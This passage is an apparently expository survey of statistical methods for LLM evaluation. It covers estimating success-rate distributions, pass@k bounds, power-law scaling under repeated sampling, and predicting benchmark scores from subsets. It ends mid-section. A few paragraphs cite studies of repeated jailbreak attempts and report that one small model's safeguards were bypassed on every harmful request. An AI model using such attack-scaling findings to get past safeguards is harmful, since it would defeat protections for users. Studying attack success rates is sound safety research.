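The chance of at least one success in ten attempts at a random question is $1 - 0.5^{10}$, or 99.9%, on benchmark A and 50% on benchmark B.

*Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) describes benchmark A in terms of coins. If someone tosses each of many coins twice and gets two heads, two tails and each mixed order about equally often, then almost all the coins must be nearly fair. We can therefore infer from the other coins that a coin that landed heads twice is probably fair too, although its raw proportion of heads is 100%.

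### How far the raw proportions are from the truth

Tian and colleagues measure the error of an estimated distribution by the earth mover's distance. Imagine each distribution as a pile of earth along a line from 0 to 1. The distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth multiplied by how far it moves. It equals the area between the two cumulative curves:

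$$W(P,Q) = \int_0^1 |F_P(x) - F_Q(x)|\, dx ,$$

where $F_P(x)$ is the share of questions with a success rate of at most $x$ under distribution $P$.

Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, illustrate why this is a sensible measure. Suppose every true rate is 0.5. An estimate that puts every rate at 0.45 has an error of 0.05, while one that puts half of them at 0 and half at 1 has an error of 0.5. Total variation distance, a common alternative, gives both estimates the maximum error of 1 because it ignores how far apart the values are.

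The obvious estimate of the distribution, a plot of the proportion of successes on each question, is too wide because each proportion includes sampling noise. With $t$ attempts, a proportion has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/t}$ around the true rate $p$. On benchmark A with ten attempts per question, the proportions differ from the true rate of 0.5 by 0.123 on average, which is also the earth mover's distance between the estimated and true distributions. Adding questions makes the plot smoother but no narrower. Increasing the attempts to 40 per question reduces the error to 0.063, consistent with an error of order $1/\sqrt{t}$.

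### Estimating moments instead

Tian and colleagues reduce the error to order $1/t$ by estimating the moments of the distribution. The $k$-th moment, $m_k$, is the average of $p^k$ over all questions. If question $i$ has $X_i$ successes in $t$ attempts, an unbiased estimate is

$$\hat m_k = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \binom{X_i}{k} \Big/ \binom{t}{k} , \qquad k \le t .$$

The ratio is the share of all possible sets of $k$ attempts that contain only successes. Each set contains only successes with probability $p^k$, so the expected value of the ratio is also $p^k$. With two attempts, the estimate of $m_2$ is the share of questions answered correctly both times, which is 0.25 on benchmark A and 0.5 on benchmark B. Subtracting the square of the mean gives the variance of the success rates, which is 0 on A and 0.25 on B.

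A computer then searches a fine grid of possible success rates for the distribution whose first $t$ moments best match the estimates. This is a standard linear program whose size does not depend on the number of questions.

A few moments are enough because polynomials can be used to bound the earth mover's distance. The distance between two distributions equals the largest difference between their averages of any function with a slope between −1 and 1. A polynomial of degree $t$ can approximate any such function on the interval from 0 to 1 with an error of at most $\pi/(2t)$. If two distributions share their first $t$ moments, every polynomial of degree $t$ has the same average under both, so the distributions are at most $\pi/t$ apart.

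Errors in the estimated moments add to this distance. The polynomial's coefficients can be as large as $3^t$, so the guarantee, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, is

$$W \le \frac{\pi}{t} + 3^t\, t \sqrt{\frac{3\ln(2t/\delta)}{n}} .$$

Each extra attempt per question requires roughly nine times as many questions to keep the second term from growing. With five attempts per question and $\delta = 0.05$, the two terms are equal at about 60 million questions. Even with unlimited questions, it takes at least 40 attempts per question for $\pi/t$ to be smaller than $1/(2\sqrt{t})$, the largest possible error of the raw proportions.

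The method does much better in practice than this worst-case guarantee. Tian and colleagues used records of 25,156 airline flights, each with at least 50 departures, to estimate how the chance of leaving at least 15 minutes late varies between flights. Estimates from six or ten departures per flight closely matched the distribution calculated from all the records. They also tested whether the chance of a puppy being male varies between litters, which no single litter could show, using the litters of at least ten from a set of about 8,000. The estimated moments were 0.497 and 0.249, close to the 0.5 and 0.25 expected if every puppy has an even chance of being male.

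For every $t$, some pairs of distributions have the same first $t$ moments but are more than $1/(2t)$ apart. Therefore, no method can guarantee an average error below $1/(4t)$, however many questions the evaluator adds.

Moment matching breaks down when $t$ is large compared with the logarithm of $n$, because the estimates of the high moments become too noisy. Vinayak and colleagues showed that maximum likelihood avoids this problem. It chooses a distribution that makes the observed counts of successes as probable as possible, and it needs no tuning. Its error is of order $1/t$ while $t$ is at most about $\log n$, and of order $1/\sqrt{t \log n}$ for larger $t$, up to a little below $n^{2/9}$. No method can improve on either rate by more than a constant factor. In the second range, going from a thousand questions to a million reduces the error by a factor of only about 1.4.

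The problem dates from the 1960s, when the psychologist Frederic Lord wanted to estimate the spread of ability among people who had each taken a short test. The methods also apply to language models if a model's attempts at a question are independent and have a fixed chance of success.

### What a fixed number of attempts can determine

The probability of exactly $c$ successes in $t$ attempts at a random question is

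$$q_c = \mathrm{E}\left[\binom{t}{c}\, p^c (1-p)^{t-c}\right] .$$

Multiplying out the bracket gives a sum of powers of $p$, none higher than $p^t$, so its average depends only on $m_1, \dots, m_t$. Two distributions that share these moments therefore give the same distribution of data, however many questions there are. Conversely, the formula for $\hat m_k$ recovers the moments from the counts. So $t$ attempts per question determine the first $t$ moments and constrain the rest of the distribution only through them.

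The chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts at a random question, which researchers call pass@k, is $1 - \mathrm{E}[(1-p)^k]$. It depends on the first $k$ moments. When $k \le t$, an evaluator can estimate it without bias by counting sets of $k$ failures:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \binom{t-X_i}{k} \Big/ \binom{t}{k} .$$

Putting the raw proportion of successes into $1-(1-p)^k$ gives an estimate that is too low on average. For a question with a success rate of 0.1, the true chance of success within ten attempts is 65%, but the estimate from ten attempts averages 49%.

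When $k$ is larger than $t$, pass@k depends on moments that the data do not determine, so it is usually only partially identified. On each of the three benchmarks in the table, two attempts would both be right on exactly a third of the questions, both be wrong on another third, and be one right and one wrong on the remaining third.

| Success rates | All right in three attempts | At least one success in ten |
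|---|---|---|
| 0 on a quarter of questions, 2/3 on the rest | 22.2% | 75.0% |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 25.0% | 90.9% |
| 1 on a quarter of questions, 1/3 on the rest | 27.8% | 98.7% |

A third attempt at each question would distinguish the benchmarks, but a million more questions with two attempts each would not. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, give a method for calculating the exact limits, which for these two-attempt results are the 75.0% and 98.7% in the table. They also prove that for every $k$ above $t$, there are two distributions that give identical data but different values of pass@k.

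The exceptions are distributions whose moments are at the limit of what is possible, such as benchmarks A and B. Two attempts on A show that the success rates have zero variance, so every rate must be 0.5. Two attempts on B show that $m_2$ equals $m_1$, which can happen only if every rate is 0 or 1. In both cases, two attempts determine pass@k for every $k$.

Extrapolation can fail even when the earth mover's distance is small, because pass@k can change very steeply when success rates are near zero. Suppose a model has a success rate of 0 on 20% of the questions in one benchmark and 0.005 on 20% of the questions in another, with all other rates equal. The earth mover's distance between the two distributions is only 0.001. But within 1,000 attempts at each question, the model would solve almost all of those questions in the second benchmark and none in the first, so pass@1000 would differ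 by about 20 percentage points.

### How repeated attempts produce a power law

Brown and colleagues reported in 2024 that when language models make many attempts at a set of mathematics problems, the negative logarithm of their average success rate falls as a power of the number of attempts. This quantity nearly equals the average failure rate once failures are rare. Hughes and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeatedly tried to jailbreak models.

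Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, point out that the power law is puzzling at first. On any single question, the chance that $k$ independent attempts all fail is $(1-p)^k$, where $p$ is the success rate. This falls exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. If $p$ is 0.01, the chance of failing every time is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000.

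The explanation is that the average includes questions with very different success rates. Let $f(p)$ be the density of success rates, and suppose it behaves like $c\,p^{b-1}$ close to zero, for some positive $c$ and $b$. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, derive the average failure rate $R(k)$ by substituting $z = pk$:

$$R(k) = \int_0^1 (1-p)^k f(p)\, dp = \frac{1}{k}\int_0^k \Big(1-\frac{z}{k}\Big)^k f\Big(\frac{z}{k}\Big)\, dz .$$

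For large $k$, $(1-z/k)^k$ approaches $e^{-z}$ and $f(z/k)$ approaches $c\,(z/k)^{b-1}$, so

$$R(k) \approx \frac{c}{k^b} \int_0^\infty e^{-z} z^{b-1}\, dz = c\,\Gamma(b)\, k^{-b} ,$$

where $\Gamma(b)$, the gamma function, is a fixed number for a given $b$. After $k$ attempts, the questions still unsolved are mostly those with success rates below about $1/k$, and the share of such questions shrinks as $k^{-b}$. If $b$ is 0.5, a hundred times as many attempts cut the failure rate only tenfold.

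Schaeffer and colleagues also prove a converse. If the average failure rate follows a power law with exponent $b$, then under mild conditions the density near zero must be proportional to $p^{b-1}$. The power law therefore disappears when there are too few hard questions. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives a version of the theorem for a density that vanishes exponentially fast near zero, in which case the failure rate falls faster than any power of $k$.

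The data fit this account. Schaeffer and colleagues used Brown's results for the Pythia models, a family of small language models, on 128 competition mathematics problems, and Hughes's results for several leading models on 159 harmful requests. The failure rate on each one fell exponentially with repeated attempts, and the distributions of single-attempt success rates had tails close to a power law. The exception was Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model. The jailbreakers got past its safeguards on every request within their budget, so it had no tail of very resistant requests, and its average failure rate fell faster than a power law.

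In a test of the theory, the exponent implied by a distribution fitted to the single-attempt success rates closely matched the exponent measured directly from the curve of average results, especially for the mathematics problems. Both exponents came from the same attempts, however, so the match shows that the explanation is consistent, not that it can forecast new results. Forecasting was tested on artificial data with a known exponent. Fitting a distribution gave about a tenth of the relative error of fitting a line to the curve, which is equivalent to saving two to four orders of magnitude of computation.

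It is less clear why real benchmarks have such tails. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers deliberately include a spread of difficulties, and that researchers pay more attention to results that follow a power law. A finite benchmark cannot follow a power law forever. After enough attempts, the average failure rate depends almost entirely on the hardest question, and it falls exponentially, or stays constant if the model has no chance on that question.

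Meir and colleagues report that exponents below 1 are more common. The mean number of attempts needed to solve a random question is the sum of $R(k)$ over all $k$ from zero, which is infinite if $R(k)$ falls as $k^{-b}$ with $b$ at or below 1. The measured mean would therefore keep growing as an evaluator sampled more questions. When $b$ is below 1 and a model works on each question until it succeeds, the number solved grows as the total number of attempts to the power $b$, so with $b = 0.5$, quadrupling the attempts only doubles the number solved. If the model instead moves to another question after every failed attempt, the number solved grows in proportion to the number of attempts, as long as there are enough unsolved questions.

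### When the tail is guessed wrongly

Any forecast of pass@k beyond the number of attempts made needs an assumption about the questions with very low success rates. A common method plots the measured results on logarithmic scales and extends a straight line through them. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) lists several faults in this method. The plotted points come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated, and their variances are unequal. The method can also predict success rates above 100%.

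The early part of the curve can also have the wrong slope. Suppose 5% of questions are impossible for a model and its success rates on the others are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The average failure rate after $k$ attempts is then $0.95/(k+1) + 0.05$, which is 52.5% after one attempt and 13.6% after ten. A straight line through these two points on logarithmic scales predicts 0.9% after 1,000 attempts, but the true rate is 5.1%. The drop over the first ten attempts comes from the solvable questions, which makes the impossible ones hard to detect.

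Kazdan and colleagues instead assume that success rates follow a beta distribution, and fit it directly to the counts of successes. They also make more attempts at hard questions, by always choosing a question with the fewest successes so far. They tested forecasts for up to 1,000 attempts against records of 10,000 attempts per question in mathematics, programming and harmful requests. Their forecasts were the most accurate overall, while straight-line forecasts did badly and the distribution-fitting method of Schaeffer and colleagues consistently underestimated success at large $k$.

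Such a forecast can be wrong even with unlimited data, because the true distribution may not be a beta distribution. Singh and Singh used Brown's records to calculate what an evaluator could conclude without assuming any shape for the distribution. The table shows failure rates for Llama 3 models on competition mathematics (MATH), school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming contests (CodeContests). The last two columns give every failure rate after 1,000 attempts that is compatible with results from 16 or 64 attempts per question.

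| Benchmark and model | Failure after 16 attempts | Failure after 1,000 | Range from 16 attempts | Range from 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 8B | 33.1% | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, 70B | 19.3% | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K, 70B | 0.80% | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, 70B | 84.2% | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

With 16 attempts, the upper limit for the larger model on MATH is about 2,600 times the lower limit. With 64 attempts, all four ranges are narrow. But these calculations assume that the evaluator knows exactly what proportion of questions has each number of successes, as if there were unlimited questions of the same kind. For a real evaluation, Singh and Singh offer a simple guaranteed interval based only on the share of questions with no successes. For 128 MATH questions with 16 attempts each, this interval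 typically runs from practically zero to 42% for the smaller model.

The beta distribution did worst on GSM8K. Fitted to results from 64 attempts per question, it predicted a failure rate of 0.001% after 1,000 attempts. The estimate from the full records, after a small adjustment for limited data, was 0.21%, with a 95% interval from 0.09% to 0.38%. Nearly all of the failure came from one problem, which the model solved 13 times in 10,000 attempts. The model's success rate was above 20% on each of the other 126 problems, and a smooth curve fitted to those gives almost no probability to a very hard problem. On the other three sets, the beta distribution predicted too high a failure rate, by 6% to 43% of the central estimate.

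These results are consistent with those of Kazdan and colleagues, who showed that the beta distribution beats other forecasting methods but did not test it on GSM8K. They show that the beta distribution's success on some benchmarks is weak support for using it on another. Even 10,000 attempts leave some doubt about the lowest success rates. On CodeContests, the model never solved 87 of the 140 problems. Treating their success rates as exactly zero gives a failure rate of 71.3% after 1,000 attempts, while allowing for small positive rates gives about 68%.

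### Estimating learnability without learning

The same approach can estimate how well a model could predict something, even when there is too little data to train the model. Suppose a researcher wants to predict a number $y$ from $d$ features, such as a person's disease risk from thousands of genes. A linear model has one coefficient per feature, and learning all $d$ of them takes a number of examples proportional to $d$. Kong and Valiant (2019), in *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime*, show that about $\sqrt{d}$ examples can be enough to estimate the share of the variance in $y$ that the best linear model would explain.

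This holds in the isotropic case, where the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances. Scale the features and $y$ to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and write $\beta$ for the list of best coefficients. The explained share is then the sum of the squared coefficients, $\beta \cdot \beta$. For one example with features $x_i$, the product $y_i x_i$ has an average of $\beta$, though it is an extremely noisy estimate. Multiplying the estimates from two different examples gives

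$$\mathrm{E}\big[(y_i x_i)\cdot(y_j x_j)\big] = \beta \cdot \beta , \qquad i \neq j ,$$

because the errors in the two examples are independent. With $n$ examples there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs to average over. If the features explain nothing, the product for each pair has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{d}$, so the average has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2d}/n$.

With 10,000 features and 1,400 examples, the estimated share of variance explained has an error of about 0.1, which is small enough to distinguish useless features from ones that explain half of the variance. The individual coefficients can't be estimated accurately, because each estimate has an error of about 0.027, while a typical coefficient is at most 0.01. Summing the squared estimates would give an explained share of about 7, when the maximum is 1. Multiplying estimates from two different examples instead of squaring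 avoids this bias, just as multiplying the results of two separate attempts at each question gives an unbiased estimate of the average squared success rate.

Kong and Valiant prove that the explained share can be estimated in this way even if the true relationship is not linear. With fewer than some multiple of $\sqrt{d}$ examples, no method can reliably distinguish pure noise from an almost perfect linear relationship. Kong and Valiant suggest using their method to decide which data to collect. For example, a medical researcher could use data from a few hundred patients to compare the potential of two kinds of genetic measurement before paying for a large study.

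The reduction in examples is much smaller when the features have unknown correlations. If the coefficients and the features' variances are bounded, the number of examples needed for an error of about $\varepsilon$ grows as $d^{1-\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$, which is close to $d$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. Without such bounds, every method needs a number of examples at least proportional to $d$, because the useful signal may lie along combinations of features that hardly vary. The photographs, text and bird sounds that Mao and colleagues measured have many such combinations, so the $\sqrt{d}$ result would not apply to them unless the researcher already knew the correlations. The correlations can be estimated from unlabelled examples, but this takes at least about $d$ of them, so the method helps most when labels are much harder to get than examples.

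## Predicting scores that were not measured

Running a full set of benchmarks can take a lot of computation. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) cites a model with 176 billion weights that needed 4,200 hours of GPU time to complete one large collection of language tests. Developers would like to run only a few tests on a new model (the target) and predict the remaining scores from the results of earlier models (the sources). This is possible because the same questions tend to be hard for different models, and a model that does well on some questions usually does well on others.

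### A latent ability model

A latent ability is an unobserved number, or list of numbers, that an analyst infers for a model to explain its scores on many questions. Psychologists developed the approach for human exams under the name item response theory. In the version that Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, describe, the probability that model $m$ answers question $i$ correctly is

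$$p_{im} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha_i \cdot \theta_m - \beta_i)}} .$$

The vector $\theta_m$ lists the model's abilities, the vector $\alpha_i$ gives how much each ability helps with the question, and $\beta_i$ is the question's difficulty. Suppose a model has abilities of 1 and 0.5, and a question has the vector (2, 0) and a difficulty of 1. The dot product of the vectors is 2 × 1 + 0 × 0.5 = 2. Subtracting the difficulty leaves 1, which the formula converts to a success rate of 73%. On a question with the vector (0, 2) and a difficulty of 2, the same model has a success rate of 27%.

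The analyst first finds the abilities, question vectors and difficulties that make the source models' results most probable. The target model then answers a small subset of the questions. The analyst keeps the question vectors and difficulties fixed and finds the abilities that best explain the target's answers. The analyst then calculates a success rate for every question the target has not answered and averages these rates with the observed results.

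For example, suppose a benchmark has 500 easy questions with a difficulty of −1 and 500 hard ones with a difficulty of 1. There is only one ability, and $\alpha_i$ is 1 for every question. A random subset of 20 contains 14 easy questions and 6 hard ones, and the target model answers 15 of the 20 correctly. The raw score is 75%. The most likely ability is 0.89, which implies success rates of 87% on easy questions and 47% on hard ones. Using these rates to predict the results on the other 980 questions gives an estimate of 67% for the full benchmark. This correction was possible because the source models' results showed that the subset was easier than the full benchmark.

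### Choosing the questions and fitting a regression

Many methods try to choose an especially informative subset. The anchor points method groups together questions on which the source models had similar results, asks one question from each group, and weights the answer by the size of the group. Bowyer and colleagues instead treat each question as a feature in a regression that predicts the full benchmark score. They use a standard procedure for selecting features, which adds one question at a time and always picks the question with the highest value of

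$$I(X_i, Y) \Big/ \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} I(X_i, X_j) .$$

Here $Y$ is the full score, $X_i$ is the score on question $i$, and $C$ is the set of questions already chosen. The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing one quantity tells us about another. The procedure therefore favours questions whose scores tell us a lot about the full score but little about the scores on the other chosen questions. In practice it picks mostly questions of medium difficulty, since a question that nearly every model gets right hardly distinguishes between models.

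The prediction step uses ridge regression, which gives each question in the subset a weight and penalises large squared weights. The penalty is necessary because there are often more questions than source models, so the data alone cannot determine the weights. Kernel ridge regression extends this method by also using products of pairs of answers, because getting two particular questions right may be more informative than the two results are separately.

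Bowyer and colleagues tested these methods on seven benchmarks from a public leaderboard with 448 models. With 30 source models and a tenth of the questions, their full method had an average error of 1.5 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for a latent ability method and 2.8 for the plain average of a random subset. When there were too few source models to identify the informative questions, the latent ability method had the smallest errors.

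The regression seems to matter more than the choice of questions. Zhang and colleagues compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. In each of 100 trials, they randomly chose three quarters of the models as sources and allowed 50 questions for each of the others. Ridge regression on a random subset reduced the average error by 37% compared with using the subset's plain average. Trying 10,000 random subsets and keeping the best one raised the reduction only to 42%.

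In Zhang and colleagues' results, the plain average of 100 questions had an error of 3.3 points on average, compared with 2.9 for ridge regression on 50 questions. This contradicts their claim that the plain average beats every other method if it gets twice as many questions.

### Why a random subset is usually good enough

Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *RANDOM IS ALMOST ENOUGH?*, explain why random subsets usually do well but occasionally give very poor estimates. Suppose an evaluator draws $k$ of a benchmark's $N$ questions and tests $M$ models on them. If each model's score has variance $\sigma^2$ across questions, and the scores of any two models have correlation $\rho$, the average error over all the models has a standard deviation of

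$$s = \sqrt{\frac{N-k}{k(N-1)}}\; \sigma \sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}} .$$

As with equally correlated tests, adding models reduces only the part with $1-\rho$, because a subset that is too easy raises every model's score.

When models with 70% accuracy and a correlation of 0.3 between them answer 100 questions from a benchmark of 1,000, each score has a standard error of 4.3 points. With many models, the typical error is usually not much more than 2.9 points. But the shared error has a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so in about 3.6% of random subsets it exceeds 5 points and most of the scores are wrong in the same direction. This affects a comparison with a fixed target much more than a comparison between two models on the same subset, where the shared error cancels.

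Ling and colleagues propose running a few "probe" models that are inexpensive to run on a pool of questions and drawing many random subsets of that pool. The evaluator keeps the subset on which the probes' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool. On 44 text benchmarks, with a tenth of the questions, this gave an average error of 2.7 points, compared with 3.2 for the plain random average and 3.3 for a latent ability method. On ten agent benchmarks, the corresponding errors were 4.8, 5.5 and 6.0 points.

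This main comparison did not include Bowyer and colleagues' regression method. Its results also conflict with the two earlier studies, in which latent ability models clearly beat the random average. The reason is unclear, but methods that must fit many parameters will do worse when there are few questions or source models.

### Target models that are stronger than the sources

Evaluators most need predictions for new models, which are often better than all earlier models. Zhang and colleagues tested this case by using the weakest half of the models as sources and the strongest 30% as targets. The table gives the average error in percentage points with 50 questions per target.

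| Method | Targets similar to sources | Targets stronger than sources |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of a random subset | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Ridge regression on a random subset | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Ridge regression on the best of 10,000 subsets | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Anchor points with a weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Latent ability model | 3.5 | 5.1 |

The methods that did best on similar models did far worse than the plain average on stronger ones, partly because regression pulls predictions towards the source models' average. Suppose the source models' true scores have a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 5 points, and sampling error in the subset score also has a standard deviation of 5 points. Half of the variance in subset scores is then noise, so the best linear prediction moves only half as far from 40% as the subset score. This reduces the expected error for another model from the same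 population, but it also means that a stronger model scoring 80% on the subset gets a prediction of 60%.

Asking more questions reduces noise but still leaves ridge regression with a large error on stronger models. Going from 50 to 200 questions cut this error only from 13.6 to 11.1 points, while the error of the plain average fell to 2.0. One likely reason is that the regression cannot use questions that none of the source models can answer. Scores on these questions are constant in the source data, so the regression cannot learn how they relate to the total score. Latent ability models may be more accurate because their formula allows the success rate on every question to keep rising with ability.

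Bowyer and colleagues found the same failure. When they chose sources from the weakest half of the models and tested the strongest 30%, the average error of their method rose from 1.5 to 10.5 points, compared with 3.1 for the plain average. Their method also ranked about 24% of pairs of models in the wrong order, twice as many as the plain average did. When they chose sources from the weakest 70% of models, the error was still 7.6 points.

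Scores were much easier to predict for models from an unfamiliar developer than for models of unfamiliar strength. When Bowyer and colleagues removed a whole family of models, such as Alibaba's Qwen models, from the sources and then predicted its scores, their method's error was still 1.5 points. Individual models can be hard to predict for other reasons, though. *ProEval* (2026) reports that it was difficult to learn anything useful from the earlier results when a target's pattern of answers differed greatly from the sources'.

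### Correcting predictions with the errors on a random sample

Augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW), a method from the statistics of missing data, uses the source models without depending on them to be right. Let $s_i$ be the target's score on question $i$ and $g_i$ a prediction of that score from the source models' results on the same question. After testing a random sample $C$ of $n$ questions, the estimate is

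$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in C} (s_i - g_i) .$$

The first term is the average prediction over the whole benchmark. The second is the average error of the predictions on the sampled questions. The general method weights each sampled question by the inverse of its chance of selection, but these weights are equal in a simple random sample.

Suppose the predictions average 60% over the whole benchmark and 58% on the sample, while the target scores 78% on the sample. The predictions are 20 points too low on the sampled questions, so the estimate for the whole benchmark is 60 + 20 = 80%. Predicting scores that are much too low does not harm the estimate, because the estimate uses the predictions only to correct for the sample being 2 points harder than the whole benchmark.

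If the predictions come from data other than the sample, the estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the predictions are, because the average error on a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the average error on all questions. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) connects this robustness with prediction-powered inference, a related family of methods. The earlier correction of a judge's scores with a random set of human labels works the same way. Zhang and colleagues fitted their predictions to the sampled questions, so their estimate can be biased when the sample is small, though the bias disappears as the sample grows.

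Better predictions make the estimate more precise. For a small sample from a large benchmark, the estimate's standard error is roughly $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(s_i - g_i)/n}$, where $s_i$ is the true score on item $i$, $g_i$ is the predicted score, and $n$ is the number of items tested. If well-scaled predictions have a correlation of $r$ with the true scores, this is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the standard error of the plain average. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the standard error by only 13%, and a correlation of zero leaves it unchanged.

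In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, AIPW had an average error of 3.3 points for similar models and 4.0 for stronger ones. For the stronger models, it beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but by only about 13% on average. With 200 questions, the gain was 2%. In Bowyer and colleagues' test on stronger models, AIPW had an error of 2.9 points and the plain average had 3.1, with overlapping confidence intervals.

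Dissimilar targets also reduce the benefit. On ImageNet, AIPW with 50 images had a lower average error than the plain average of 100 images, but a higher error for the models least like the source models. *BayesAME* (2026) reports that a Bayesian extension of AIPW matched or beat the original on two difficult question sets. A better prediction method still cannot make the source models informative about a target that behaves quite differently.

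### Predicting whole benchmarks

An evaluator can also use a model's scores on some benchmarks to predict its score on a benchmark it has never been tested on. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) treats this task and the choice of a few questions as the same problem of predicting scores from an incomplete collection of earlier responses.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 published scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled 23.3% of the possible combinations. They converted percentage scores $s$ to $\log(s/(100-s))$, a scale on which a rise from 98% to 99% counts about as much as a rise from 50% to 67%, and put all benchmarks on a common scale. Their prediction for model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

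$$\hat x_{mb} = \bar x + c_m + d_b + u_m \cdot v_b ,$$

where $\bar x$ is the overall mean, $c_m$ is the model's average advantage, $d_b$ reflects how high scores on the benchmark usually are, and $u_m$ and $v_b$ are lists of two numbers. As in a latent ability model, the product $u_m \cdot v_b$ allows a model to be better on some kinds of benchmark than on others. Using more than two numbers per list made predictions of hidden scores worse in a closely related method.

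When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest, the median error was 4.6 points. When they predicted from five benchmarks, which they selected using the same data, the median error on the other benchmarks was 3.9 points, or 4.6 if they used only cheap benchmarks. They also predicted the scores of 27 models using only data from before each model's release and five of that model's scores. The median error was 4.8 points, so newer models were only slightly harder to predict.

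This is consistent with the failures on stronger models. Zhang and colleagues left a large gap in strength between sources and targets, while a newly released model may be only slightly better than its predecessors. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also note that a few of the misses were large, which a median does not show.

Predictions with an error of 4.6 points can help a developer decide which tests to run, but the error is often too large to distinguish two leading models. Some of the error comes from the published scores, about four fifths of which are developers' own figures. A score can also change by more than five points with different testing software. The predictions cannot reveal a new kind of failure that none of the earlier scores reflect.

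### Why the abilities themselves are not identifiable

Good predictions do not mean that the inferred abilities have a definite meaning. Let $R$ be a rotation, and replace every ability vector $\theta_m$ with $R\theta_m$. If the analyst also replaces every row $\alpha_i^T$ with $\alpha_i^T R^{-1}$, the two changes cancel:

$$(\alpha_i^T R^{-1})(R\,\theta_m) = \alpha_i^T \theta_m .$$

Rotating all the ability and question vectors together leaves their dot products, and therefore every predicted success rate, unchanged. Suppose model A has abilities (1, 0), model B has abilities (0, 1), and a question has the vector (2, 0). The dot products with the question are 2 for A and 0 for B. After a rotation by 45 degrees, A has abilities (0.71, 0.71), B has (−0.71, 0.71) and the question has the vector (1.41, 1.41), but the dot products are still 2 and 0. A appears to have none of the second ability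 before the rotation and as much of it as B afterwards.

Doubling every ability and halving every question vector also leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does adding a constant to every model's abilities and adjusting the difficulties to compensate. As with equivalent sets of network weights, no amount of data can distinguish between these sets of values. The choice between them matters only for interpreting the individual numbers.

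Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLEVAL*, tested how much this matters in practice, using the results of 3,811 language models on 9,523 questions from five benchmarks. They repeatedly fitted IRTNet, a neural network version of a latent ability model, with 232, 512 or 1,024 abilities per language model. They then compared the values that different fits gave the language models for each ability. The average correlation between fits was about zero, whichever number of abilities they used.

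Rotation explains only part of this instability. After Arda and colleagues rotated each pair of fits into the best alignment, the correlations rose to 0.43, 0.17 and 0.10 for the three sizes. Neural networks can represent the same results in more ways than a simple product of vectors can, and most of the hundreds of abilities may not be needed to predict these five benchmarks.

Their alternative, SkillEval, ties each ability to a named skill. A language model lists the skills each question requires, and clustering merges the resulting 13,276 descriptions into 100 skills. In the fitted model, only the skills listed for a question affect its success rate, and more skill can never lower that rate. An analyst can no longer rotate the abilities freely, because a rotation would mix skills that different questions require. Across five fits, the abilities had an average correlation of 0.96.

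This stability comes partly from the design, since all five fits used the same list of skills for each question. The result does not show how much the abilities would change if another language model had listed the skills. Some independent evidence suggests that the labels are meaningful. Human annotators accepted 83.6% of 780 sampled pairings of a skill with a question, and the abilities correlated with accuracy on new questions that required the same skills, at 0.73 on average.

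IRTNet still predicted individual answers to new questions slightly better than SkillEval, with an accuracy of 69% compared with 67.6%. Its predictions of the language models' average scores over all five benchmarks had a correlation of 0.993 with the true averages, compared with 0.989 for SkillEval. SkillEval did better on single benchmarks, with correlations of 0.98 for mathematics and 0.97 for following instructions, compared with 0.85 and 0.72 for IRTNet.

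Arda and colleagues explain that IRTNet's predictions for a given language model were too high on some benchmarks and too low on others, so the errors largely cancelled in the average. In addition, 61% of the new questions came from one benchmark that both methods predicted well. IRTNet therefore predicted the overall average well, although the abilities it estimated had no stable meaning and some of its predictions for single benchmarks were poor.

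### One general ability or similar benchmarks?

A single factor often explains most of the differences between models' scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac in which one factor explained 85% of the variance in 591 models' scores on 12 benchmarks. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's own data, all 133 benchmarks contribute to the main factor with the same sign, and ranking models by this factor gives largely the same order as ranking them by average score. Their second factor separates coding and long-document tasks from competition mathematics and web search. But an earlier study of 29 models on 27 tasks found three factors, which its authors interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

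The share of variance that one factor explains is largely a restatement of the correlations between benchmarks. If $B$ benchmarks all have correlation $r$ with one another, the main factor explains a share of

$$\frac{1+(B-1)r}{B} .$$

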